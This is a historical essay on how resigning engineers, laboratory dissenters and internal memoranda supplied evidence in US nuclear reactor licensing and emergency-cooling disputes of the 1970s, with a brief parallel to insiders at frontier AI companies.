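# Resigning engineers and dissident insiders as sources of evidence in nuclear licensing disputes and frontier AI

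## What challengers to a reactor licence could not see

Since 1954, private companies in the United States have been able to own and run nuclear reactors with a licence from a federal agency. The same law lets people whose interests a reactor might affect ask for a hearing on the licence, and by the early 1970s citizens' groups were doing so in growing numbers. These groups were short of evidence because reactor manufacturers, electric utilities and the regulator held the designs, test results and safety calculations, and nearly everyone able to interpret them worked for one of the three or depended on them for money. Some of the missing evidence came from insiders, who are present or former employees, contractors or officials who know something from their work that outsiders cannot readily learn. How much an insider could change depended on the procedure their evidence had to go through.

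### How a reactor got its licence

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued reactor licences until early 1975. Congress had told it both to promote and to regulate nuclear power, and critics blamed this dual role for lax regulation. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 moved regulation to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but the licensing steps changed little. Gross (1976) complained about this in *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, a law-journal note sympathetic to the challengers.

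A utility had to apply first for a construction permit, submitting a preliminary safety analysis report, and later for an operating licence, submitting a final one. These reports described the plant and the expected consequences of various accidents. The final report for the Pilgrim plant at Plymouth, Massachusetts, ran to five volumes. The agency's regulatory staff read the report, sent back questions and had the utility amend it until they were satisfied. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of up to fifteen outside scientists and engineers, made its own review and published its conclusions. A licensing board then held the public hearing. One of its three members was qualified to run such proceedings, and the other two had technical or other relevant expertise. The law required a hearing before every construction permit, but before an operating licence only if somebody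 with an interest asked for one.

The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months for applications filed in 1966 to nearly 38 months for those filed in 1970, according to Cohen's *Innovation and Atomic Energy*. By the time the licensing board held its hearing, the regulatory staff and the utility had usually settled their differences. *Nuclear Power Licensing and Regulation* (Green, 1972) described the two as typically allied, with the opposition coming from public groups.

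The board decided the points in dispute. On everything else, it checked only that the record and the staff's review were adequate, without repeating the safety review. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969, challenged this rule when it opposed Pilgrim's operating licence, and lost. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Commission*, Judge McGowan (1974) wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that it was close to ludicrous to expect the board's two technical members to go over everything the staff and the advisory committee had produced in many months of work. He was surely right about the workload. But it follows that the board could seldom probe a flaw unless one of the parties already suspected it.

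### An intervenor's path

In April 1971 the AEC gave notice that it was considering Pilgrim's operating licence. UCS and the Sierra Club jointly petitioned to join the case and became intervenors, the term for outside parties to a licensing hearing. Gross noted that, on paper, intervenors had the same rights as the utility and the staff. They could offer evidence, demand documents and question witnesses.

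An intervenor first had to list the specific claims, called contentions, that it wanted the board to decide. UCS filed 31 on radiological and safety matters. The board rejected 17 as irrelevant, too general or plainly without merit, and UCS waived three. The board treated another ten as attacks on the AEC's regulations or on its criteria for emergency core cooling systems, which flood a reactor's core with water if a broken pipe drains it. That left one contention for the hearing. UCS then tried to add nine more, but the board rejected those too.

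The treatment of the ten needs some explaining, because it decided what sort of evidence was worth having. In June 1971 the AEC had issued interim criteria for emergency cooling. A reactor passed if calculations by a suitable method showed, among other things, that the metal tubes around the fuel would get no hotter than 2,300°F in an accident. McGowan set out three different reasons that someone might give for thinking a reactor's fuel tubes would nonetheless turn dangerously brittle:

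- the plant does not match the approved design;
- the approved design cannot keep the temperature below the limit;
- the limit itself is too high.

Only a claim that a plant does not match its design is about that particular plant. A challenger who doubts the design or the limit is disputing the rule, and a licensing board could not consider such a challenge. UCS insisted it was disputing Pilgrim's compliance, but its only proof concerned a test procedure behind General Electric's calculation method, and McGowan remarked that it had offered no evidence specific to Pilgrim. An outside group probably had no source of such evidence beyond the utility's own report. The AEC had meanwhile announced a national proceeding on the cooling criteria, and the board left the ten questions to it. Pilgrim got its licence before that proceeding ended.

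Contentions failed in other cases too because they were too general. One licensing board of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission observed that lack of specificity was by far the most common objection that utilities and staff raised. The board agreed with some of these objections, but it let other vague contentions through for the time being because the intervenors had so little information to draw on.

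Discovery, the stage at which parties can demand documents and answers from one another, came too late to solve this problem. In a dispute over the Zion plant in Illinois, for example, the intervenors contended that the utility had miscalculated how far pressure would rise inside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, after a loss of cooling water. Westinghouse, which supplied the reactor, had done the calculations. In March 1973 the intervenors obtained a subpoena for its computer codes, the input values and the engineering reasons for choosing them. Westinghouse objected, and the licensing board cancelled the subpoena three weeks after issuing it, in part because it was not convinced that the intervenors had been unable to ask much earlier. One board member suggested that they do their own calculations instead of searching Westinghouse's for mistakes.

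An appeal board reversed that decision and gave its reasons in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Commonwealth Edison Company (Zion Station, Units 1 and 2)* (1974). Under the rules, discovery on a contention opened only once the board had admitted it, so an earlier request might well have failed. The appeal board also noticed that the staff's pressure analysis, which the intervenors were supposed to be able to use instead, rested partly on unverified conclusions from the utility. The ruling was a clear win for the intervenors, but it came in March 1974, nearly a year after the hearing was due to start.

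An intervenor had to give specific details to get a contention admitted, but those details were often in documents the intervenor could not get until a contention was admitted.

At Pilgrim, the one surviving contention concerned hydrogen, which forms when hot fuel tubes react with steam and can explode if enough collects. The hearing took three days in December 1971. UCS called no witnesses and planned to prove its case by cross-examining the utility's and the staff's witnesses. The board then confined the questions to the amount of hydrogen that would form if the emergency cooling worked, since a larger amount would imply that a system meeting the AEC's criteria could fail. UCS therefore could not ask about the accident that worried it. McGowan thought the board had no choice, and given the rule, he was probably right.

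The board issued its decision on 13 September 1972, and the utility had its licence two days later, before any appeal. An appeal board upheld the decision that December. Appeal boards were the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's last level of appeal for the parties until 1990. UCS then went to federal court and lost on every point in 1974. McGowan added that many such technical battles must be won or lost at the agency. The procedure is still in use. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order (Ruling on Intervention Petition)* (2026), a licensing board ruled on a request to intervene over a four-reactor plant in Texas.

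### Where the evidence was

When opponents of the Bailly plant in Indiana sued for the AEC's records under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency released more than 11,500 pages. In *Porter County Chap., Etc. v. United States Atom. En. Com'n*, District Judge Sharp (1974) reviewed what it had withheld: seven pages of lawyers' advice, about 90 pages of handwritten notes by staff of the AEC and Argonne National Laboratory, and cuts on some fifty other pages. About fourteen pages contained disputed proprietary information, company information that a regulator may withhold because disclosure could harm the company's competitive position. Most of these were charts of a General Electric system for treating waste gases. Sharp found that the opponents, as parties to the licensing case, could have seen even those if they had agreed not to pass them on.

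The page counts make the agency look a little more open than it was, because the few things it cut included the opinions of individual staff members and advisers, where a doubt about safety would appear. Courts mostly allowed this. In *Comey v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), a dispute over the advisory committee's minutes, the Seventh Circuit held that the agency had to release purely factual passages if they could be separated from the rest, but could withhold deliberations. The court sent the question of 9,000 further pages, on other plants, back to the lower court. Committee members could attach separate views to the committee's public report, but the staff had no similar option. McGowan, discussing environmental statements, held that an agency may state a single position and that a "minority report" from its dissidents was neither required nor practical.

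A larger limit is that the Freedom of Information Act covers only records the government holds, so it did not reach tests or concerns that a manufacturer had never sent to Washington. Companies could also withdraw some documents they had submitted. In *Westinghouse Electric Corporation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Gibbons (1977) upheld a rule that let a company ask the NRC to keep a document confidential. The NRC weighed the harm to the company's competitive position against the public's right to know the basis of a decision. If the NRC refused the request, the company had at least thirty days to withdraw the document, and the NRC would not formally consider it once withdrawn. Companies could not withdraw information that became the basis of a general rule.

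UCS did obtain two internal government papers relevant to Pilgrim. One was a letter of December 1971 in which, by UCS's account, researchers at the AEC's Oak Ridge National Laboratory told the director of regulation that the 2,300°F limit was too high to keep the fuel tubes from becoming brittle. The other was a memorandum of February 1971 in which the AEC's head of reactor development wrote that there was as yet "no assurance" that emergency coolant would arrive at the intended rate and in time. Neither paper was in the record of the case. McGowan discussed them anyway and was not persuaded. The memorandum predated the criteria, and the AEC had openly conceded that its knowledge was incomplete and said that it compensated with cautious assumptions. Other government experts disagreed with the letter. Still, the doubt about the 2,300°F limit was reasonable, since the final criteria, which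 took effect in January 1974, lowered it to 2,200°F.

Lack of money made all of this worse. Gross reported that an intervention cost about $100,000 on average, while a utility might budget $500,000 to $1 million for its side. Senator Edward Kennedy listed nine instances in which groups had withdrawn because they could not pay. Even with money, experts were hard to find, since people in the field feared losing their jobs, consultancies and research grants if they helped. Intervenors relied instead on inexperienced graduate students or people from neighbouring disciplines. In 1974 Kennedy proposed that the new commission pay the costs of intervenors in need, and Senator Lee Metcalf proposed that it give them technical help. Gross thought Metcalf's proposal would have let the agency's own reactor experts advise citizens without fear of reprisal. House negotiators insisted on dropping both amendments.

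Cohen studied licensing cases from 1966 to 1978 and found that intervenors' attempts to hold up a licence by procedural manoeuvre mostly failed, and that the long delays came mainly from the staff's own work on serious safety and environmental questions. A substantive doubt could therefore slow a licence down if somebody was in a position to raise it.

### What an insider can supply

Insiders can help a challenger in four ways, and each way meets a different obstacle.

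Insiders can bring documents, such as memoranda or test reports, that others can check without trusting the person who took them. The documents still have to enter the record, and their date and context matter, as UCS discovered with its two papers.

Insiders can also report first-hand facts, such as how a crew installed a component or what a test showed before anyone wrote it up. Pilgrim's opponents lacked such facts. A fact about one plant could survive the board's sorting of contentions, unlike a general argument about cooling systems. But most employees can report on only the small part of a plant that they see. First-hand evidence consists of documents and first-hand facts, and doesn't include a witness's opinion about risk.

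Expert interpretation is a trained opinion about what the facts mean for safety. Intervenors badly needed it because they could seldom hire experts. But it is the easiest contribution to counter, since the other side can nearly always produce more experts. McGowan held that the AEC did not have to withhold a licence just because researchers disagreed, since scientists are rarely unanimous.

The fourth contribution, knowing what to ask for, may leave no trace in the record, because an insider can advise challengers without testifying or facing cross-examination. At Zion the intervenors demanded "all documents" on the pressure calculations, and the utility protested that tens of thousands of items would qualify. The intervenors' lawyer replied that they had to ask this broadly because they did not know what the utility had, and the Atomic Energy Commission's appeal board agreed. Somebody who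 had worked on those calculations could have quickly named the code and the doubtful assumption.

The same question now arises for frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They hold most of the evidence about how they trained a model, how it behaved in internal tests and which results worried their staff. Outsiders depend heavily on the system card, a company's report on its tests of a model and their results, and the company decides what goes into it. A company may also offer a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Any careful reader can look for gaps in its reasoning, but only someone with contrary evidence can contest its facts, and that person will often be an insider.

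## Government scientists and internal memoranda in the emergency cooling hearing, 1972 to 1973

In January 1972 the AEC opened the national proceeding on emergency cooling, to which the Pilgrim board had left ten of UCS's contentions. A government scientist's doubts about the criteria themselves could count as evidence in this proceeding, unlike in a licensing case. Several government scientists and engineers voiced such doubts while still working for the AEC or its laboratories.

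### How emergency cooling could fail

In most American reactors, water carries heat away from the core. If a large pipe broke, the water would rush out, a stage engineers call blowdown. Control rods would stop the chain reaction, but radioactive material already in the fuel would keep producing heat, at first about 7 per cent of the reactor's previous output. Without water, that heat would be enough to melt the core.

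Engineers had long counted on the containment to hold in the radioactivity even if the core melted. In October 1967 an AEC task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory conceded that a melting core might breach it. According to Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), a history sponsored by the NRC, the public's protection from then on depended mainly on the emergency cooling.

Emergency cooling water has to enter the reactor and then flow between the fuel tubes, whose metal is called cladding. When cladding gets very hot, it can swell until it blocks the channels between the tubes. It also reacts with steam and turns brittle, and if enough tubes shatter, the core may collapse into a heap that water cannot get through. The damage depends on both how hot the cladding gets and how long it stays hot.

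By early 1971 the AEC's own contractors had found problems at each of these points. In November and December 1970, researchers at the AEC's test site in Idaho ran four "semiscale" tests. They heated a small model core electrically, let the water escape and then injected emergency coolant. About 90 per cent of the coolant flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and the rig had one coolant loop where a commercial plant has two to four, which made it easier for the water to miss the core. The tests showed that the accepted methods of calculation had missed something important, but given these differences, they did not show that a real system would fail.

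Researchers at Oak Ridge found that cladding could swell by more than 100 per cent, where industry experiments had put the maximum at 60 per cent. They also found serious embrittlement after two minutes at 2,500°F or 35 minutes at 1,950°F. The manufacturers maintained that cladding would hold at temperatures up to 2,700°F.

### How the test results got out

The AEC's regulators knew less about this work than one might expect. Milton Shaw ran the AEC's reactor development division, which paid for the safety research. Walker recounts in a later book, *Three Mile Island*, that Shaw saw the regulatory staff as an obstacle and even forbade emergency cooling researchers to discuss their work with the regulators.

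Early in 1971 Stephen Hanauer, technical adviser to the AEC's director of regulation, took charge of a task force on the cooling problem. One of Shaw's officials told him that eight of the twelve researchers on a key Idaho project were about to lose their jobs for lack of money, and that the laboratory had already dismantled the semiscale rig. Hanauer asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?" and the official told him about the Oak Ridge cladding results.

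The AEC tried to keep all this inside the agency. The first disclosure came in February 1971, when a researcher at a safety meeting complained to colleagues about the budget cuts and appealed to industry for money. Rumours of the semiscale results began to spread, and two members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, hastily wrote to the committee, which released his letter. The *Washington Post* put the tests on its front page on 26 May. So far as Walker records, nobody involved in these disclosures was a dissenter passing papers to intervenors.

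The AEC issued its interim criteria on 19 June 1971, before Hanauer's task force had finished. Walker thought the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons, because more than fifty plant applications were waiting and the Joint Committee was about to hold hearings on licensing delays. Some members of the task force considered the computer programs behind the criteria unproven. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, passed on his staff's doubts about the 2,300°F limit, probably in the letter that UCS cited in the Pilgrim case.

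UCS published its own report in July 1971, concluding that emergency cooling was likely to fail in a real accident. Walker found nothing new in it except its clear presentation. Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led UCS's reactor work. But in *Henry Kendall*, an interview with Aaserud (1986), he said that UCS alone had gathered and understood the new information, and that it kept receiving more for years. Both accounts could be right, because the July report drew on tests already in the news and UCS obtained internal papers later.

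### The parties and the questioning

The interim criteria did not settle the doubts about emergency cooling. In December 1971 the licensing board for the Indian Point II plant in New York announced that, because of those doubts, it lacked the information to grant a licence. The AEC hoped that one national hearing would keep it from having to repeat the same argument in dozens of separate cases.

The hearing opened on 27 January 1972. Ford and Kendall (1974), in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, listed the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a consortium of eighteen utilities, and the Consolidated National Intervenors, a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. They described the hearing board's three members as AEC employees, although one was dean of engineering at the University of Virginia. The hearing was meant to resemble a legislative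 inquiry more than a trial, but witnesses testified under oath and the parties could question them. According to Ford and Kendall, no earlier public hearing had let outsiders examine the AEC's safety policy or how the agency had made it.

The board sat for 125 days and finished in July 1973, with 22,380 pages of transcript and about as many pages of documents. Kendall recalled that by early 1972 he and Daniel Ford were UCS's entire reactor effort and carried the technical case for the whole coalition. Ford had come to the subject from economics, and the industry and the board spent most of a day on whether he was qualified to question witnesses before the board let him. Myron Cherry, the coalition's lawyer, was more aggressive. He accused Hanauer of withholding information about record-keeping and talked of perjury, which infuriated the AEC's lawyers.

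Ford's questioning of Shaw on 6 April 1972 did more damage. He asked which experiments justified using steady-state heat-transfer formulas to calculate a blowdown. Engineers had derived these formulas from tests in which flow and temperature stayed constant, but both change violently in a blowdown. Shaw could not recall any experiment that justified their use, and he gave similar answers for several hours. He had apparently prepared badly, so his answers alone do not prove that no justification existed. But the question was a good one, and the AEC's own safety advisers later gave an uncomfortable answer to it.

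### The laboratory dissenters

According to *Three Mile Island*, the main revelation of the hearing was that a number of government reactor experts, including AEC regulatory staff and researchers from Oak Ridge and Idaho, shared some of the critics' doubts. They worried mostly about the computer programs that predicted how emergency cooling would perform. On 9 February 1972, Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, wrote to the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, that he had a "basic distrust" of elaborate calculations that nobody had checked with full-scale experiments. He thought that when failure would be serious, somebody had to verify that the programs erred on the side of caution.

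Most of the experts who agreed with Weinberg said only that nobody could tell how large the safety margin was. UCS, for the intervenors, made the stronger claim that emergency cooling would probably fail. The industry's lawyers got some of the doubters to admit errors in their calculations, and the corrected figures made the interim criteria look better. The AEC replied that it had allowed for ignorance by building in pessimistic assumptions. For example, designers had to treat all the emergency water injected during blowdown, a quarter to a third of the supply, as lost.

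Among the Oak Ridge dissenters, Ford singled out Philip Rittenhouse, an engineer who tested materials. According to the Kirkus review of Ford's later history of the AEC, *The Cult of the Atom* (1982), Rittenhouse's testimony prolonged the hearing and shattered his career, and dissenters knew they were risking their jobs. Kendall told Aaserud that government researchers had come under pressure, before and during the hearing, to keep quiet about their results and what these implied. He also remembered a graduate student in nuclear engineering who stopped helping UCS after learning that a critic would have no future in the field.

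Ford and Kendall were partners on one side of the case, so their accounts do not confirm each other. Shaw's ban on contact with the regulators is better evidence, since a historian working for the NRC reported it. The ban also suggests that regulatory officials, as well as the intervenors, learned something from the hearing, because they could now hear sworn public testimony from researchers whom Shaw had told not to speak to them.

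During the hearing, these doubts emerged mainly from sworn witnesses under questioning and from written answers that the board ordered. Few were leaked, whereas leaks and rumours had brought out the semiscale results in 1971. Some internal papers, including a memorandum that Hanauer wrote during the hearing, became public through freedom of information law.

Kendall had been an insider, as a member of JASON, a group of scientists who advised the US government. He told Aaserud that he had at first assumed the AEC and the industry did not know about the technical problems. During the hearing he came to believe that they were covering the problems up. UCS then spent six months persuading the consumer advocate Ralph Nader to join the campaign. By 1973 UCS had given up on the AEC and Congress and was appealing directly to the public.

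Kendall thought that almost every problem of this kind needed people both inside and outside, and that very few people could do both jobs well. Talking about nuclear weapons, he said friendly insiders were vital for keeping the technical record accurate, especially where the government kept secrets. The cooling hearing fits this division of labour rather well, because the laboratory staff had done the experiments and understood their limits but could not demand answers from Shaw in public.

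### The advisory committee's refusal

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had worried about core melting for longer than anyone else in the AEC's system, and the intervenors wanted to question it. The committee refused before the hearing began. On 10 January, its chairman, Siess (1972), told Schlesinger in *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* that the public should receive the committee's advice only as written consensus reports, and that neither its members nor its staff should therefore take part in person.

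There is a reasonable case for this, since members may speak more freely in private if nobody can cross-examine them about it later. But a consensus report leaves out the disagreements a challenger most needs to know about, and this was the only body in the system independent of both the regulatory staff and the manufacturers.

In September 1972 the intervenors tried another way in and asked the board to make the committee answer 86 written questions. The board allowed fifteen outright and three more with limits or conditions. The committee answered seventeen, and its chairman swore to the answers, which appear in Siess (1972), in *Responses by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the Interrogatories*. They conceded a good deal:

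- The main heat-transfer tests did not demonstrate that emergency cooling systems work. They supplied data for the calculations.
- Nobody had measured how cautious the approved calculation methods were, and the committee knew of no analysis that put confidence limits on their results.
- The committee listed thirteen aspects of the methods that nobody had yet proved to be cautious, including the treatment of blocked channels and of brittle cladding.
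- One factor in the calculations, which set the flow of water past the hottest fuel at 0.8 of a reference value, was arbitrary.

In answer to one question, the committee agreed with L. J. Ybarrondo, a specialist who doubted that the steady-state formulas were necessarily cautious. Ford had pressed Shaw on this point six months earlier.

The committee plainly did not mean its concessions as an admission that the reactors were unsafe. It still believed that with suitable choices of input, and for an interim period, existing reactors could run without undue risk to the public, a position close to Weinberg's. The concessions were still valuable to the intervenors, because the industry could hardly dismiss the AEC's statutory advisers as unqualified. With written answers, however, the intervenors could not follow up a vague reply on the spot as Ford had done with Shaw.

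### What changed in December 1973

The regulatory staff proposed stricter criteria in April 1973. The commissioners adopted them almost unchanged, and the AEC issued the final rule on 28 December.

| | Interim criteria, June 1971 | Final criteria, December 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,300°F | 2,200°F |
| Oxidation at any point on the cladding | No numerical limit | 17 per cent of its thickness |
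| Share of all the cladding that may react with water or steam | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Shape of the core | Water must cool the cladding before it turns brittle | Swelling, rupture or other distortion must not prevent cooling |
| Calculations | Water injected during blowdown counts as lost | Further requirements to deal with weaknesses in the computer programs |

The oxidation limit may be the most interesting change. Cladding oxidises more the longer it stays hot, so a cap on oxidation accounts for time, which a temperature limit alone does not. The Oak Ridge results had pointed to this problem in 1971, and the advisory committee's sworn answers suggested a limit based on time at temperature. The two limits also work together, because above 2,200°F cladding turns brittle at lower levels of oxidation, according to later research by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

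For the temperature limit, the staff cited embrittlement experiments in the hearing record, but the account in *Three Mile Island* suggests a fairly direct link between the dissenters and the final rule's treatment of the core's shape. After reading Weinberg's letter, Schlesinger asked his staff in what ways the interim criteria were and were not cautious. They listed more than twenty cautious assumptions and "a few nonconservative aspects", including core collapse and swollen cladding. They then concentrated on the nonconservative aspects, and the final rule dealt with both of these problems.

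The AEC would probably have tightened its criteria somewhat even without the hearing, because it had called them interim and already had the Oak Ridge results. But it also had those results when it issued the criteria in June 1971, and it still chose 2,300°F. The best explanation seems to be that the laboratories supplied the evidence and the hearing made it hard for the AEC to ignore. The intervenors mattered because they kept the questioning going, although the staff did not adopt their view that the systems were likely to fail.

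The staff estimated that the new rule would force some plants to cut their output by up to 20 per cent. The industry complained that the costs could be prohibitive and the gain in safety slight. Kendall called the changes cosmetic and wanted cuts of 50 per cent or more. A Westinghouse official had privately told Ford that the hearing was having a "good effect" on the company by bringing problems to everyone's attention. Westinghouse redesigned its fuel to run cooler in an accident, and the manufacturers began new experiments and improved their computer models.

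The AEC changed its management of safety research as well as the numbers in the rule. In 1973 its next chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, put safety research on water-cooled reactors under a new director and pushed for a large increase in the budget for that research. *Three Mile Island* also describes the cooling controversy as one of the significant causes of the AEC's abolition.

The dissenters' testimony was much less useful in court. Nader sued to shut down or restrict twenty plants that were operating under the interim criteria, relying partly on testimony that contradicted the AEC's conclusions. Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. NRC* (1975) records that the federal appeals court in Washington refused to order this, holding that such testimony did not oblige the agency to act. McGowan had taken the same view of scientific disagreement in the Pilgrim case.

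An outside review supported the more modest doubts about emergency cooling. *American Physical Society Reports on Light-Water Reactor Safety* (F.A.S. Public Interest Report, 1975) described the findings of a committee of the society that had spent a year studying reactor safety. The committee had no reason to doubt that emergency cooling would work in most circumstances, and it noted that many engineers in the field, perhaps most, thought the 1973 criteria too strict. But it also found that the experiments could not show convincingly that the system as a whole was conservative, and it blamed much of the public dispute on the lack of any measured margin. Weinberg had said much the same in February 1972. At a Nuclear Regulatory Commission meeting in 2007, a speaker remarked that the agency had relied on the criteria's limits of 2,200°F and 17 per cent for more than thirty years.

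### Hanauer's memorandum on containments

In the same week the board ruled on the 86 questions, Hanauer raised a different safety problem with his colleagues, without the public's knowledge. His memorandum of 20 September, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Pressure-Suppression Containments* (1972), went to a handful of senior regulatory officials with a covering note that called it "an idea to kick around".

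An ordinary containment is large and strong enough to hold all the steam from a broken pipe. A pressure-suppression containment condenses the steam by forcing it through a pool of water in General Electric's designs or over ice in Westinghouse's, so the building can be smaller and weaker. But any steam that gets past the water or ice adds pressure that the building may not withstand.

Hanauer thought the disadvantages outweighed the benefits. He recommended that the AEC discourage such designs and, after a date perhaps two years away, stop accepting them in applications for construction permits. He did not propose closing existing plants. His reasons were specific:

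- The staff had re-examined General Electric's ten-year-old tests and now believed that the company's interpretation, which the AEC had accepted, was wrong, because it used data from tests that did not apply to accident conditions.
- At the Quad Cities 2 plant in Illinois, five valves between the two parts of the containment had stuck partly open. A valve stuck in this way lets steam bypass the pool. The plant had recently added extra position indicators, and these had not shown the fault correctly.
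- The same amount of hydrogen is more dangerous in a smaller building, because it makes up a larger share of the air.
- The cramped layout made it harder to inspect and test the reactor's equipment.

He added that it was not even clear that these containments saved much money once all the costs were counted.

Joseph Hendrie, another senior member of the regulatory staff and later chairman of the NRC, replied five days later. Hendrie (1972) called the idea attractive in some ways and agreed that ordinary containments had the advantage of simplicity. But he wrote that the whole nuclear field had accepted pressure suppression, and he warned that reversing the policy "could well be the end of nuclear power". A reversal would call licensed plants into question, make plants then under review impossible to license, and cause more turmoil than he could stand to think about. His note was two short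 paragraphs long and disputed none of Hanauer's technical points.

Accounts differ on when the two notes became public. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), writing after the Fukushima accident of 2011, said it had obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act and released them in October 1972. The AEC would have had to release frank internal advice within weeks, at a time when courts were letting it withhold deliberations. The records of the dispute date from 1978. In July of that year, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission answered Hanauer's concerns in a 160-page report, *A technical update on pressure suppression type containments* (1978). Its summary said the concerns had "recently" become a subject of discussion in Congress and among the public. Either the 1972 release attracted almost no notice or, as seems more likely, UCS misremembered the year.

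A Senate subcommittee planned a hearing on the two notes for September 1978 but cancelled it after somebody broke Hendrie's jaw. Hendrie and Hanauer answered a senator's questions about the notes in 1980. That August, Hendrie wrote to the subcommittee's chairman to defend a wider set of his internal papers from 1972 to 1974, which he had made public in 1978 and UCS had criticised (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1980). He wrote that the papers were cryptic, sometimes humorous and sometimes bad-tempered, that their readers had known the background, and that UCS had put the worst possible interpretation on them. This is a fair warning about internal memoranda in general, but it is less convincing for the note of September 1972, which gives its reasons plainly.

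Hanauer's proposal was not adopted. Three General Electric engineers who resigned in 1976 raised a related problem, the forces that an accident would put on pressure-suppression containments. In 2011, by UCS's count, all 35 boiling-water reactors operating in the United States still had containments of this type.

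## The three General Electric engineers who became expert witnesses

On 2 February 1976 Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, three managers in General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California, resigned and contacted the press. They said they would work full time for a ballot measure to restrict new reactors in California. About two weeks later they testified before the Joint Committee. Unlike Hanauer and the laboratory scientists, they came from a manufacturer, and the Freedom of Information Act did not cover its own files.

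### The resignations

According to Time's *The San Jose Three*, Bridenbaugh, 44, headed an industry group that reviewed containment safety devices; Hubbard, 38, had designed control rooms and worked with government regulators; and Minor, also 38, was responsible for the design of many safety and control systems.

In his resignation letter, which a New Zealand student newspaper reprinted as *Gregory Minor*, Minor (1976) said he was leaving because of "a deep conviction" that reactors and nuclear weapons endangered all life on the planet. He wrote about sabotage, plutonium and wastes that would threaten health for thousands of generations. He also recalled that in his early days at Hanford, the government's plutonium site in Washington State, somebody left a container on the doorstep for his family's urine samples. He didn't mention a fault in any particular reactor.

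Critics could soon also point out that all three engineers belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a Californian organisation that sought to strengthen human relationships and teach reverence for life. Bridenbaugh admitted that its classes and discussions might have "sensitized" them to the hazards of nuclear plants. They had decided to leave in December but waited, and they planned the announcement with James Burch, a fellow member and the president of Project Survival, a group campaigning for the ballot measure. Time reported that Burch helped them get the greatest possible effect. The magazine, which favoured nuclear power, did not doubt their sincerity but complained that they had offered no new arguments for their change of mind.

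The engineers said they had told their superiors about their doubts. A General Electric spokesman said the engineers had never mentioned "any broad concern about their work or about nuclear power". Both statements could be true if the engineers had complained only about particular equipment.

The coordination and the foundation are good reasons to be careful with the engineers' opinion that nuclear power was too dangerous. They matter much less for a claim that a part had cracked, because General Electric and the NRC could check it. The three may have helped their cause by resigning, but they also gave up well-paid jobs.

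Californians rejected the measure, Proposition 15, on 8 June by about two to one. Shortly before the vote, the state legislature passed three milder laws, one of which bars new nuclear plants until the federal government has approved a way to dispose of their waste.

### The charges and the replies

Senator John Pastore, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and had promoted nuclear power for two decades, invited the three to testify along with Robert Pollard, an NRC project manager who had also just resigned. Before the hearings, Nader praised all four for their moral courage in *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*. The hearings ran from 18 February to 4 March. The committee's record, *Investigation of charges relating to nuclear reactor safety* (1976), fills 1,797 pages.

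The day before the hearings opened, the NRC's chairman, William Anders, asked the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards whether the four engineers had raised any safety issue it did not know about, and whether anything they said called for action. The committee divided the charges among five working groups. The committee's *Working Group No. 4* (1976), the transcript of one group's public meeting on 25 March, records General Electric and the NRC staff answering many of the engineers' charges one by one.

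The three engineers mixed several kinds of evidence. Their objections to plutonium and long-lived waste were moral convictions, which no working group could settle. Their view that certain defects made plants unsafe was an engineering judgement, which depended on probabilities and margins that other engineers estimated differently. They also reported facts about cracked, vibrating or poorly tested equipment. Their jobs put them in a good position to know these facts, though perhaps not always at first hand.

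General Electric's replies on fuel and control rods were fairly short:

| Charge | What General Electric accepted | What it disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration in the core was damaging the metal channels around the fuel, and the cure meant drilling used fuel at high risk to the public | Some channels could have worn through, and plants showing signs of this had cut their power and plugged the holes that caused the vibration | It had drilled used fuel outside a reactor, and new fuel could arrive already drilled |
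| Vibration was making the seals on instruments in the core fail | Seals had failed | Radiation had made them brittle, and they also failed in older models that hardly vibrated |
| Late in a fuel cycle, the control rods shut a reactor down less effectively | Its earlier calculations had not been cautious enough, and some plants now had to run below full power late in the cycle | The loss of power was an economic problem, not a safety one |
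| Control rods were losing boron, which absorbs neutrons | Rods had failed at the Dresden 1 plant in Illinois | Those were special test rods, and it had seen no loss from production rods |
| Part of the mechanism that moves the control rods was cracking | It had recently found cracks | No mechanism had failed to work, even in tests lasting six times its expected life |
| A control rod might drop out of the core, and the safeguards against this were patches | It had added systems to help operators | These were properly designed systems, and the engineers had named a monitor that serves a different purpose |

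General Electric confirmed most of the underlying facts but disputed the engineers' interpretation of them. Its reply on the seals is convincing because vibration cannot explain failures in reactors that barely vibrate. If the engineers were wrong about the monitor, the mistake is a little embarrassing, because two of the three had worked on controls.

An NRC official said the probability of a dropped-rod accident at ten older plants was below one in a trillion per reactor per year, so they needed no new equipment. The working group's chairman, Herbert Isbin, asked why newer plants had such equipment if the accident was that unlikely. The official replied that it was really a matter of historical precedent.

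The feedwater spargers, pipes that spread incoming water around the inside of the reactor vessel, led to a longer argument. The engineers said that vibration was breaking spargers, replacing them exposed workers to radiation, and nobody could detect a broken one while the plant was running. General Electric had inspected twenty plants and found cracks in six. It agreed that operators couldn't detect a crack, but said that a large opening would show up as uneven power across the core. No sparger had come apart. The NRC staff added that even a complete break would leave the reactor vessel intact, so it would not cause a loss of coolant.

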